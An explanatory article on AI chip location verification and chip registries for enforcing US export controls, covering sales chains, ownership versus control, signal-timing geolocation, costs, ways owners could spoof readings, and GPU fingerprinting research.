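# Chip location verification and registries as evidence of who controls AI chips

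## Where is a chip, who owns it and who controls it?

Chip location verification and chip registries are two proposed ways to track advanced AI chips after they are sold. AI chips are high-end processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. Location verification uses the time a chip takes to reply to a signal to work out how far the chip can be from a server whose location is known. A chip registry is a database that links each chip's identifier to an owner and usually to a declared site. Much of the interest in both comes from the United States, which restricts exports of the best chips and has had trouble finding out where they go.

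The restrictions date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Their official purpose, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to keep China from obtaining technologies that would modernise its armed forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. BIS decides which chips need an export licence and rules on the applications. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. It can fine violators itself but depends on the Department of Justice for arrests and prosecutions. The controls cover specialised data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, but not ordinary gaming GPUs.

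US export controls on chips have expanded over a long period, with several reversals, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a looser policy on some sales to China. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case and under strict conditions. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them.

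A licence requirement can depend on where a chip is going or on which company is receiving it. A chip bound for China needs a licence because of its destination. Under a requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023, an exporter also needs a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is in China, even when the company itself is somewhere else. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms this. The same requirement covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur that belongs to a Beijing company is therefore treated, for this purpose, much like a buyer in Beijing, and measuring the chip's location could not reveal who owns the buyer.

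Morrison Foerster describes the broader aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models. If that is the aim, a chip's location is a proxy for who gets to use it. It is a good proxy in cases of smuggling. The research group Epoch AI has compiled allegations of diversion, in which chips move to a place or user that their export authorisation does not allow. By the end of 2025, the allegations added up to diverted or missing chips with the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. That is about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch estimates China had imported legally or produced at home. Some of the allegations are probably false or inflated, and other cases will have gone unnoticed. But a problem of even half that size would explain why legislators want to know where the chips are.

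### The sales chain

Nvidia knows only some of its customers, which is why a special system for tracking its chips may be needed. Its annual filing for fiscal year 2026 distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia itself, from indirect customers, who buy its products through another company. The direct customers include server builders, distributors and system integrators, along with some cloud companies and AI model developers. The indirect customers also include cloud companies and model developers, as well as ordinary businesses and public bodies. One direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue that year, so direct sales are concentrated, but the products then reach a much wider group of buyers.

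In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald describe how AI chips reach the companies that install them. A chip designer such as Nvidia sells to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mounts the chips in complete machines. The server builder may sell these machines to a distributor. A few large firms, including Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics and TD Synnex, dominate distribution. They rarely deal with end customers and instead sell through resellers, which are smaller firms spread around the world. A reseller then supplies the company that will install the machines. Some sales skip one or more of these steps.

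Each seller's invoice identifies only the next buyer, so the designer's records stop at the server builder or distributor unless somebody further down passes information back. A reseller has commercial reasons not to, since its customer list is a large part of what it has to sell. The law does little to fill this gap. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Warning signs in a transaction do create a duty to ask questions, and BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding awkward information. A foreign reseller is liable under US rules for its own sales, but violations are hard to prove because the evidence is in the files of a private company abroad, and American officials may need a foreign government's cooperation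 to see it.

BIS is not much better placed than Nvidia to know where chips are. Exporters must file details of their shipments, and licence applications list quantities and end users. These records show the total exported over time, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to log which chips are now in which building. Avellar and Grunewald note an exception for data centres with a special pre-approved status, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Otherwise, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. It also lacks the staff to inspect every site. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would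 fully close its resource gap.

Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that in the usual case a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Checking the chips' location addresses this method directly, but is much less obviously useful when the chips never leave the building.

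### Five facts, and an example

The last sale is not the end of the story. The company that buys the chips can lease them to another company, which can rent out time on them to a third. None of these steps need move a chip by a metre, so it helps to keep five facts apart:

- the site, which is the place where the chip physically stands;
- the registered owner, which is the person or company named as owner in a registry;
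- the operator, which is the company that runs the servers in which the chip sits;
- the tenant, which is a customer who rents computing time on chips that someone else owns or runs;
- the beneficial controller, which is the person or organisation that ultimately decides what the chip computes, whether through ownership, a contract, finance or a nominee.

A big technology company that trains its own models on its own chips in its own data centre is the owner, operator and controller of those chips, and there is no tenant. The distinctions between these roles matter when different companies hold them.

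In this invented example, 128 servers in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore, hold 1,024 H100-class chips, eight to a server. A Malaysian leasing company owns the chips, which it bought from a reseller in Singapore, and leases them to a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The neocloud runs the servers and rents all of them to one tenant, a Singapore company unconnected to the reseller. The tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the parent's staff decide which models the tenant trains. The parent is therefore the beneficial controller, although it has never bought, leased or handled the chips.

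The example doesn't depend on anyone lying. The chips are at the location listed in the paperwork, the leasing company owns them, and the tenant's real name is on the rental contract. Renting chips this way was also not clearly illegal for most of the period since 2022. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, though BIS could attach conditions to a licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese parents.

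Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and a similar case there is now in dispute. In November 2026 BIS put seven South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. BIS also listed Apex, Alibaba's own unit in Singapore. Alibaba replied that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Tan also reports that Malaysian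 company filings name Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix. Those filings show who owns Speedmatrix, but not for whom it ran its servers.

The table shows what three kinds of evidence could establish about the hypothetical chips in Johor, assuming each works as intended and nobody has tampered with it.

| Fact | In the invented example | Location check | Registry | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
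| Site | A data centre in Johor | Yes, as a rough area | Only as declared | Only if the contract names the site |
| Registered owner | The Malaysian leasing company | No | Yes | Not usually |
| Operator | The neocloud | No | Only if the registry has an entry for it | Yes |
| Tenant | The second Singapore company | No | No | Yes |
| Beneficial controller | The parent in China | No | No | No, but the tenant's name is a lead |

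The location check answers the fewest questions, but its answer is the most reliable because it rests on a physical measurement rather than anyone's declaration. Burga told AI Frontiers that the method could show whether a chip is still in the country to which the exporter sent it, but not exactly where it is or what the customer does with it. Supporters see these limits as an advantage because customers worry about surveillance, but they also mean the check cannot identify a tenant.

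Requiring the registry to also record the people behind each registered owner would not solve the problem in the last entry of the registry column. In the Johor example, an official could trace the leasing company to its shareholders, find that they are respectable Malaysian investors, and be no closer to finding the parent in China. The leasing company holds title to the chips, which it got from the reseller, but the parent controls them through the tenant's contract to rent the neocloud's servers. Investigating ownership further would help in a different case, where the parent had secretly bought the leasing company.

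The rental contract comes closest to showing who controls the chips, but it is the document outsiders are least likely to see, because the neocloud and the tenant keep it in their own files. It identifies only the party that signed it. Whether the neocloud knows about the tenant's parent company depends on how carefully it checked the tenant before renting out the servers.

### Two purposes

How much these gaps matter depends on what the evidence is for, such as enforcing export controls or establishing who trained a particular AI model.

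For enforcement, Avellar and Grunewald separate three checks: whether the chips remain in authorised places, whether the organisations that acquire or use them are legitimate, and whether the computing serves a prohibited purpose. Only the first concerns the site, and a location check alone can be enough for it. If the 1,024 chips stopped responding from Johor and started responding from Shenzhen, that would be strong evidence of diversion, and BIS could open an investigation without knowing who now has them. The evidence does not have to be conclusive. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, and they would use a suspicious reading as grounds for a video inspection or a visit. A location check is not enough for the rule about companies with Chinese parents, which depends on who the buyer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.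 After November 2026, the tenant's parent can matter too.

Attribution starts with evidence of how chips were used and works back to who was responsible. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls might later help to monitor international agreements on AI. Suppose such an agreement forbade training runs above a certain size, and inspectors found signs of a forbidden run on the chips in Johor. Nobody would dispute the chips' location or the name of the leasing company, which has never seen the tenant's code. The inspectors would need to know who was using the chips during the weeks of the run, and on whose instructions. A server's owner and site may stay the same for years, while the neocloud can give it to a new tenant from one week to the next, so an accurate list of this month's tenants may point to the wrong company for a run that ended in the spring.

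A false attribution is also more serious than a false alarm about a chip's location, which only wastes an inspection, because it accuses a company, or the country behind it, of something it did not do. It would be reasonable to inspect because of a location reading but not to treat that reading, or a registry entry, as proof of who trained a model.

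## How can the timing of a signal show where a chip is?

A location check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, to time a chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be nearby. Network researchers used this principle well before anyone applied it to AI chips. In *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning*, Abdou and van Oorschot (2016) designed a system that lets a web browser check where a website's server is. They cited a decade of research that found a strong correlation between internet delays and geographical distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, explains how the method could help enforce export controls.

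### The exchange

Suppose that a landmark in Singapore checks one of the 1,024 chips in the Johor data centre. The procedure, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe it, goes like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark. The landmark sends a challenge, in effect a long random number, and starts its clock.
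2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. Without it, any computer in Johor could answer while the chip was somewhere else. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner could otherwise store the chip's first answer, move the chip and send the stored answer again, so the challenge has to be new each time. It also has to be unpredictable, or the owner could collect the answers in advance. The landmark can do all the timing, so tampering with the chip's clock would achieve nothing.

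A later, unsigned implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors who study networks and security. It explains that most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor (CPU) handles the connection, passes the challenge to the GPU and relays the signed answer. This does not weaken the timing as long as the CPU cannot copy the GPU's key. If the CPU were in Johor and the GPU in Shenzhen, the challenge would have to travel to Shenzhen to be signed and back again, and the extra delay would reveal that the GPU was not in Johor.

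After the first contact, the landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range, and each of them typically takes 20 measurements. Each landmark keeps only its shortest time, because congestion can only delay a reply, so the shortest time is the closest to the time the signal needed to travel.

### From time to distance

During the round trip, the signal covers the distance between the landmark and the chip at least twice, once in each direction. In optical fibre it travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The maximum distance is therefore:

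**distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond**

If the Johor chip's reply reaches Singapore after 4 ms, the chip is at most 400 km away. That radius includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, but the nearest point of mainland China is more than 2,000 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 26 ms to answer over fibre. A 4 ms reply therefore rules out mainland China, but it does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because its owner could move it to Singapore or that part of Sumatra and still pass the test.

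The formula gives a valid maximum distance even if the signal takes different routes out and back. Each leg is at least as long as the straight line between the two points, so a detour can only make the calculated maximum too large.

Radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals faster than fibre does, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. Using that speed in the formula gives a limit that no equipment can beat, but also a larger circle. For the 4 ms reply, the limit grows from 400 km to 600 km, which still excludes mainland China. The difference matters more in other places. Brass and Aarne experimented with real delays and concluded that, at vacuum speed, the check might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be. They would start with the fibre speed and switch if faster links turned out to be a serious problem.

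Even at fibre speed, a 4 ms response shows only that the chip is within 400 km of the landmark, when it may be only 25 km away. Light in fibre would travel 25 km and back in a quarter of a millisecond. Indirect cables, network equipment and the chip's own work in signing the challenge take up the rest of the time. The landmark could tighten the limit by subtracting a standard allowance for signing, but Tee and Happel warn that an owner who made the computation run faster, for example by overclocking the chip, could use the time saved to hide extra distance. Each millisecond saved would hide another 100 km.

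Tee and Happel ran into this problem with their own proposal, which replaces the stored key with a test that recognises each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. One run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by only 1%, or 29 ms, a chip could be 2,900 km farther away without the timing showing it, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Any computation the chip has to do must therefore be very fast or take a very predictable time.

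### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A reply after 4 ms proves that the chip is fairly near Singapore, but a reply after 60 ms does not prove that it is far away. It shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, a range that includes both Johor and most of China. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a slow connection. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

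Bad connections are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. The message may travel 11,050 km, passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Estimating distance directly from the delay would therefore wrongly place Shanghai as far from Seoul as Europe is. The formula avoids this error because it gives only a maximum distance, in this case 35,600 km. But no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so at fibre speed a reply that takes 200 ms or more doesn't rule out any location.

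A regulator can deal with this by setting a time limit for each landmark. The table shows the fastest possible reply from three cities in countries subject to US chip controls. A faster reply means the chip is not in that city. The first distance comes from the Johor example, and the other two come from Brass and Aarne.

| Landmark | Restricted city | Distance | Fastest reply over fibre | Fastest reply at vacuum speed |
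|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Singapore is an easy case because an honest chip in Johor could reply in under 26 ms even over a poor connection. A chip in Gdansk has only 1 ms to reply, so it needs a direct connection to a landmark very close by. Brass and Aarne would therefore put only a few landmarks on each continent far from restricted countries, but one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia. They thought several dozen would be enough for the whole world.

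If a chip's reply misses the time limit, its location is unproven, but that doesn't establish a violation. The implementation outline recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst, because a cheating owner can easily delay a reply. Honest owners with slow connections would have to improve them or show where their chips are in another way.

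### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's maximum distance defines a disc on the map, and the chip must lie inside all of the discs. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, also gets a reply from the Johor chip, after 5 ms. Its disc has a radius of 500 km and excludes the part of the Singapore disc furthest from Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, gets its reply after 14 ms. Its disc has a radius of 1,400 km and contains the whole Singapore disc, so it does not narrow down the chip's location any further.

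One nearby landmark can therefore narrow down a chip's location more than dozens of distant ones can. Alpay and Alpay's measurements on rented GPUs support this. For a machine supposed to be in Sofia, they got timings for 30 landmarks, but the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. When they tested 11 false locations around the world, the discs excluded nine, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik.

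They did much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. For a server with an Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre chip, they got timings from 169 devices. One device reported a reply in less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location, so they discarded that timing as an error in the register. Using the other 168, they placed the server within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be and excluded all 11 false locations. The nearest device had received its reply in 0.79 ms, which gives a disc with a radius of 79 km. For an older V100 chip they used 167 devices, but the smallest disc had a radius of 298 km and the result was accurate only to within 270 km.

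These are good figures for the network part of the check. But Alpay and Alpay timed replies from the server's network connection, without waiting for a GPU's signature, and identified the GPU separately by measuring its memory delays. A check that includes a signature will take longer, so its discs will be larger.

Many geolocation systems aim for more precision than the discs allow. The implementation outline proposes that landmarks regularly ping one another to learn how long messages usually take to cross known distances in their region. A curve fitted to these measurements would give a likely maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observations below it. This makes the discs smaller, but about one observation in 20 lies beyond the maximum. The outline cites research that achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United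 States with 450. Because this is a median, half of the errors were larger. That precision may be good enough for deciding which chips to inspect, but an official who has to defend a conclusion would do better to rely on the larger disc, because it follows from the speed of light rather than from past network delays.

### The Japan and China study, and a prototype

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with two invented cases. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first case, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. In the second, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. Brass and Aarne used real average delays between data centres in these cities, taken from WonderNetwork, a company that publishes such measurements.

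The one-way time for a signal from Tokyo to Osaka was 4.665 ms. At 200 km per millisecond, this puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so Brass and Aarne concluded that it was implausible that the chip was in China. Part of North Korea was within the limit, but they thought it extremely unlikely that a signal from there could reach Osaka so quickly. The one-way time from Shanghai was 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. This limit could not rule out China, so a regulator would have grounds to investigate.

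The study shows that ordinary internet connections can be fast enough to separate Tokyo from China, even with the landmark in another city. But the Tokyo result depends on assuming that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre. At vacuum speed, the same 4.665 ms gives a limit of about 1,400 km, which reaches the Chinese coast, so the Tokyo chip would no longer pass. A landmark in Tokyo would solve that problem. The Shanghai reading does not establish that the chip was in China, because a chip in Tokyo with a slow enough connection would have produced the same result. The study used no AI chips, so its times do not include any signing.

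Engineers have since tried the exchange on Nvidia's H100, with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald describe as "rudimentary" but successful. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's own servers, to provide the landmarks, so nobody had to build a landmark network. Neither account gives the number of chips, their response times or the accuracy of the result. The prototype is therefore evidence that an H100 can do its part of the exchange, but it does not show how well the method would work for thousands of chips behind many companies' firewalls. Rented landmarks may also add delay. The implementation outline advises against data centres that send traffic over a cloud company's private network, because the detour can slow the signal's trip.

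Trade associations for the technology and chip industries argued in a letter that using signal timing to locate chips was untested and that someone should first validate it at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, responded by citing the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's statement that a software method was "technically feasible to develop". It called the associations' demand a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia has since built software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's own servers.

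Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. This suggests that tracking a large fleet is practical. Google's task is much easier than tracking chips that someone else owns, though, because Google controls both the chips and the network and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

### GPS, radio and IP addresses

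GPS is usually more accurate than signal timing, but its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers notes, and they are easy to fake. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, while Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of timing methods at between 10 and 1,000 km. They also cite researchers who built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200. In another demonstration, a University of Texas team used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. Faking the signals would be even easier for the owner of a smuggled chip, since the receiver would be in the owner's own building.

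A chip could also detect signals from mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi routers whose positions are known. In cities this locates the chip to within about 50 to 500 metres, but it requires an antenna, and an owner can imitate the signals. Checking a chip's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, needs no extra hardware because databases already link addresses to places. But a virtual private network (VPN) can make traffic from Shenzhen appear to come from Johor. Abdou and van Oorschot rejected IP addresses for their own system because they are so easy to falsify.

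All of these methods rely on information that the owner handles before it reaches the regulator. Timing is much less precise, but the landmark makes the measurement itself. A VPN does not help an owner hide a chip in Shenzhen, because sending its messages through Johor only makes their journey longer. Owners do have ways to distort the timing, which limits how far anyone can trust a reading.

GPS-like signals could still be useful near borders, where a disc of 100 km may cover two countries. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast authenticated signals that are harder to fake. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data-centre owners or users would probably have to install antennas to receive them, and that the chip might need a secure clock nearby to detect recordings of old signals.

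### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They estimated that each landmark would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. At the top of both ranges, 40 landmarks would cost $120,000 to set up and $260,000 a year to run, or $900,000 over three years. That is within their total but leaves little for developing the software on the chips.

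In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald gave a much higher estimate. They put the cost of developing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, at under $1 million, and the cost of the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The annual range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, numbers that Transformer had already attributed to IAPS. The newer estimate therefore assumes several times as many landmarks, and the figures imply that each costs roughly four times as much per year, or more. Some of the extra spending may improve accuracy, since more landmarks make it more likely that one will be near the chip.

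Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to pay for the network and consider the cost low compared with those companies' profits. Even the highest estimate is less than 3% of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS. But the estimates cover only the firmware and the landmarks. Data-centre operators would also have to open their firewalls to the landmarks and keep the connections working, and somebody would have to investigate chips that failed the location check.

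### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method cannot follow chips through shipping and warehousing, so it would not detect a diversion in progress. This gap is serious because smugglers often re-export chips before anyone installs them. A chip that goes straight from a warehouse in Malaysia to Shenzhen has no Malaysian reading to compare with later ones.

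If the new owner in Shenzhen lets the chip contact a landmark, its slow replies may reveal that it has moved. But a smuggler is more likely to block the connection. The landmark then receives nothing, just as it would if the chip were broken, in storage or switched off for maintenance. Some data centres also disconnect their machines from the internet for security, and O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for location checks.

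The implementation outline would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, so that a chip that stopped responding without explanation would stand out. Somebody would also need a list of the chips that should be responding, because otherwise nobody would know that a chip was missing if it had never contacted a landmark.

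## How far can a location reading be trusted?

A location reading can mislead a regulator even when the chip's owner is honest. The maximum distance calculated from the chip's reply time is reliable. Mistakes can occur when the regulator uses that distance to pass or fail the chip, because it must then decide how slow a reply to accept.

### Honest errors

Keeping the shortest of 20 measurements removes most of the delay caused by congestion, which comes and goes, but an indirect route can last for months. If the Johor data centre's internet provider sent its traffic to Singapore through Hong Kong, all 20 replies would be late, and taking more measurements, even the next day, would not help.

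Landmarks can also fail to get a timing. Alpay and Alpay had to try 48 landmarks to get their 30 timings for Sofia. Their B200 server did not answer ordinary pings, so they sent it another kind of request. A missing timing matters most when it is the one from the nearest landmark.

The regulator therefore has to set its time limit above the fastest reply an honest chip can give, and a dishonest owner can use the slack between the two. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each millisecond of slack leaves about 100 km of uncertainty. Suppose the Johor chip can answer the Singapore landmark in 4 ms but sometimes takes 12 ms. A limit of 12 ms passes nearly all of its replies, but it leaves 8 ms of slack, so the owner could put the chip at the end of another 800 km of cable and still pass when the network is quiet. A limit of 6 ms reduces this to 200 km, but the chip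 will then fail whenever the network is busy, even if it has never moved.

An uncertainty of 800 km would not matter much for export controls in Johor, but even one millisecond of timing uncertainty is too much in Gdansk because Kaliningrad is so close.

The vacuum-speed limit has the opposite problem. Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS estimated that it might fail more than half of honest chips, in which case a failed check would be very weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 chips have been smuggled into China. If all 100 fail, along with half of the 9,900 honest ones, only 2% of the 5,050 failures will be smuggled chips. If just one in 1,000 honest chips fails instead, 91% of the roughly 110 failures will be smuggled chips.

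If one check in 1,000 fails even though the chip hasn't moved, hourly checks on the 1,024 chips in Johor would produce about 25 such failures a day. They would probably come in bunches because the chips share an internet connection. This is one more reason to flag only persistent failures.

### Deliberately false readings

The IAPS report sorts dishonest owners by how much they would spend on cheating and how much they fear getting caught. A large US technology company would risk little. A shell company might spend a lot but would still want to stay hidden, while a hostile state might not care who noticed. Brass and Aarne concluded that if a shell company or a hostile state were cheating, even the best timing methods would not reliably locate its chips in every case. How far a reading can be trusted in those cases depends on the kind of deception.

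An owner may relay the exchange by having equipment in one country pass messages to and from a chip in another. Like a VPN, a relay makes the messages' journey longer, so the maximum distance is still correct as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. The relayed exchange passes only if the added delay fits within the time limit. A pass then proves that the chip is within the distance the limit allows, though it may not be in the building where the connection appears to end.

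This reasoning depends on the landmark doing the timing. In some designs, the chip instead measures its own distance from known servers. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that an owner could then imitate those servers inside a private data centre. He proposes that the chip also authenticate the servers, so that it accepts timings only from real ones.

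A copied identity key does more damage. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has. With a copy of the key, an ordinary computer in Johor could sign the challenge while the chip was in Shenzhen. A 4 ms reply would still prove that something holding the key was within 400 km of Singapore, but not that the chip was. This fraud is harder on a large scale if every chip has its own key, because hiding the whole Johor data centre would require copying 1,024 keys.

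An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report any response time. The IAPS report cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. That is more than the distance from Qingdao to Seoul, but not enough to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. The discs from uncompromised landmarks remain correct, so a false disc that does not overlap with them reveals the problem, but one that does overlap may go unnoticed. Landmarks close to restricted countries give the most useful readings, but Brass and Aarne warn that landmarks inside China would be within physical reach of the Chinese military.

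Owners can also delay replies on purpose. This only enlarges the discs, but it can mislead systems that instead estimate a likely location from typical network delays. In 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues, added delay moved a machine's estimated location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A regulator that relied on such estimates could send inspectors to the wrong country.

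A chip that stops responding provides no new readings. Its last reading still proves where it could have been at the time, but becomes less useful every day. If a chip has to respond only once a year, it could easily spend a month training a model in Shenzhen between readings from Johor, which would be impossible if it responded from Johor every hour.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel presented the test that recognises chips by manufacturing differences, their answer to copied keys, at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, so the records show the order in which the units arrived. This order varies from chip to chip. The chip maker would record the results before sale, and a landmark would later ask for them again. Every challenge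 includes a new number, called a seed, which changes the race.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They treated eight of each ten runs as the maker's records and compared the other two with them. The closest match was the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they got 100%. That is encouraging, but with so few chips the 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%. At an error rate of 1.5%, the program would misidentify about 15 of the 1,024 chips in Johor, and that many chips are harder to tell apart than 24. The test also matched each run to the closest of the 24 known chips, so the accuracy figures do not measure how reliably the program would reject a machine that was not on the list.

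Nobody has tested whether the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes. The method also requires that the owner cannot simulate the chip quickly enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel say that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the system. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who defeated one could not be sure of defeating the next.

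Registration might also be a burden for the chip maker. One new seed a day for five years comes to about 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the maker would have to spend almost 12 hours testing each chip before selling it.

The topology certificates that Alpay and Alpay proposed in June 2026 use a different fingerprint: a map of how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. Each certificate combines this map with network timings from landmarks and includes cryptographic hashes, short codes that stop matching if anyone alters the data. Alpay and Alpay designed the certificates for tenants who want to check whether a cloud company has given them the hardware they paid for, in the place it promised. A tenant can run the test without the chip maker's help, and someone else can check the certificate without a GPU.

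The map was very stable. Alpay and Alpay ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots, all of which correlated above 0.999 with the first. They could also tell the type of chip from its map. A V100 has undivided memory, an H200's memory is split in two, and a B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, with a delay of 30 clock cycles when crossing between them. A cloud company would therefore have trouble passing off an old V100 as a B200.

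The test also distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products. Distinguishing a thousand chips of the same model in a data centre is harder, and Alpay and Alpay relied on earlier research by others for evidence that this is possible.

They argue that the fingerprint would expose a relay in which a stand-in machine answered for the real chip, because the stand-in could not reproduce the chip's map. But they measured the map and the network timings separately, so although the hashes can show that nobody changed the two records afterwards, they cannot show that the GPU and the internet connection were in the same building. Proving that would require the map itself to arrive within the time limit, and a full snapshot of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, which raises the same timing problem as Tee and Happel's test. The certificates are therefore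 better at catching a cloud company that substitutes cheaper chips than at catching a determined smuggler.

### Reducing the slack

5G CATS, a design that Rajaraman and colleagues published in November 2026, aims to reduce the slack in the time limit. The GPU's package also contains a 5G radio, a security processor and a switch that can stop the chip from computing. A licensed mobile carrier runs a separate 5G base station for each approved data centre, and this station serves as the landmark. Messages reach the package by radio without going through the server, so the server's software can't add delays.

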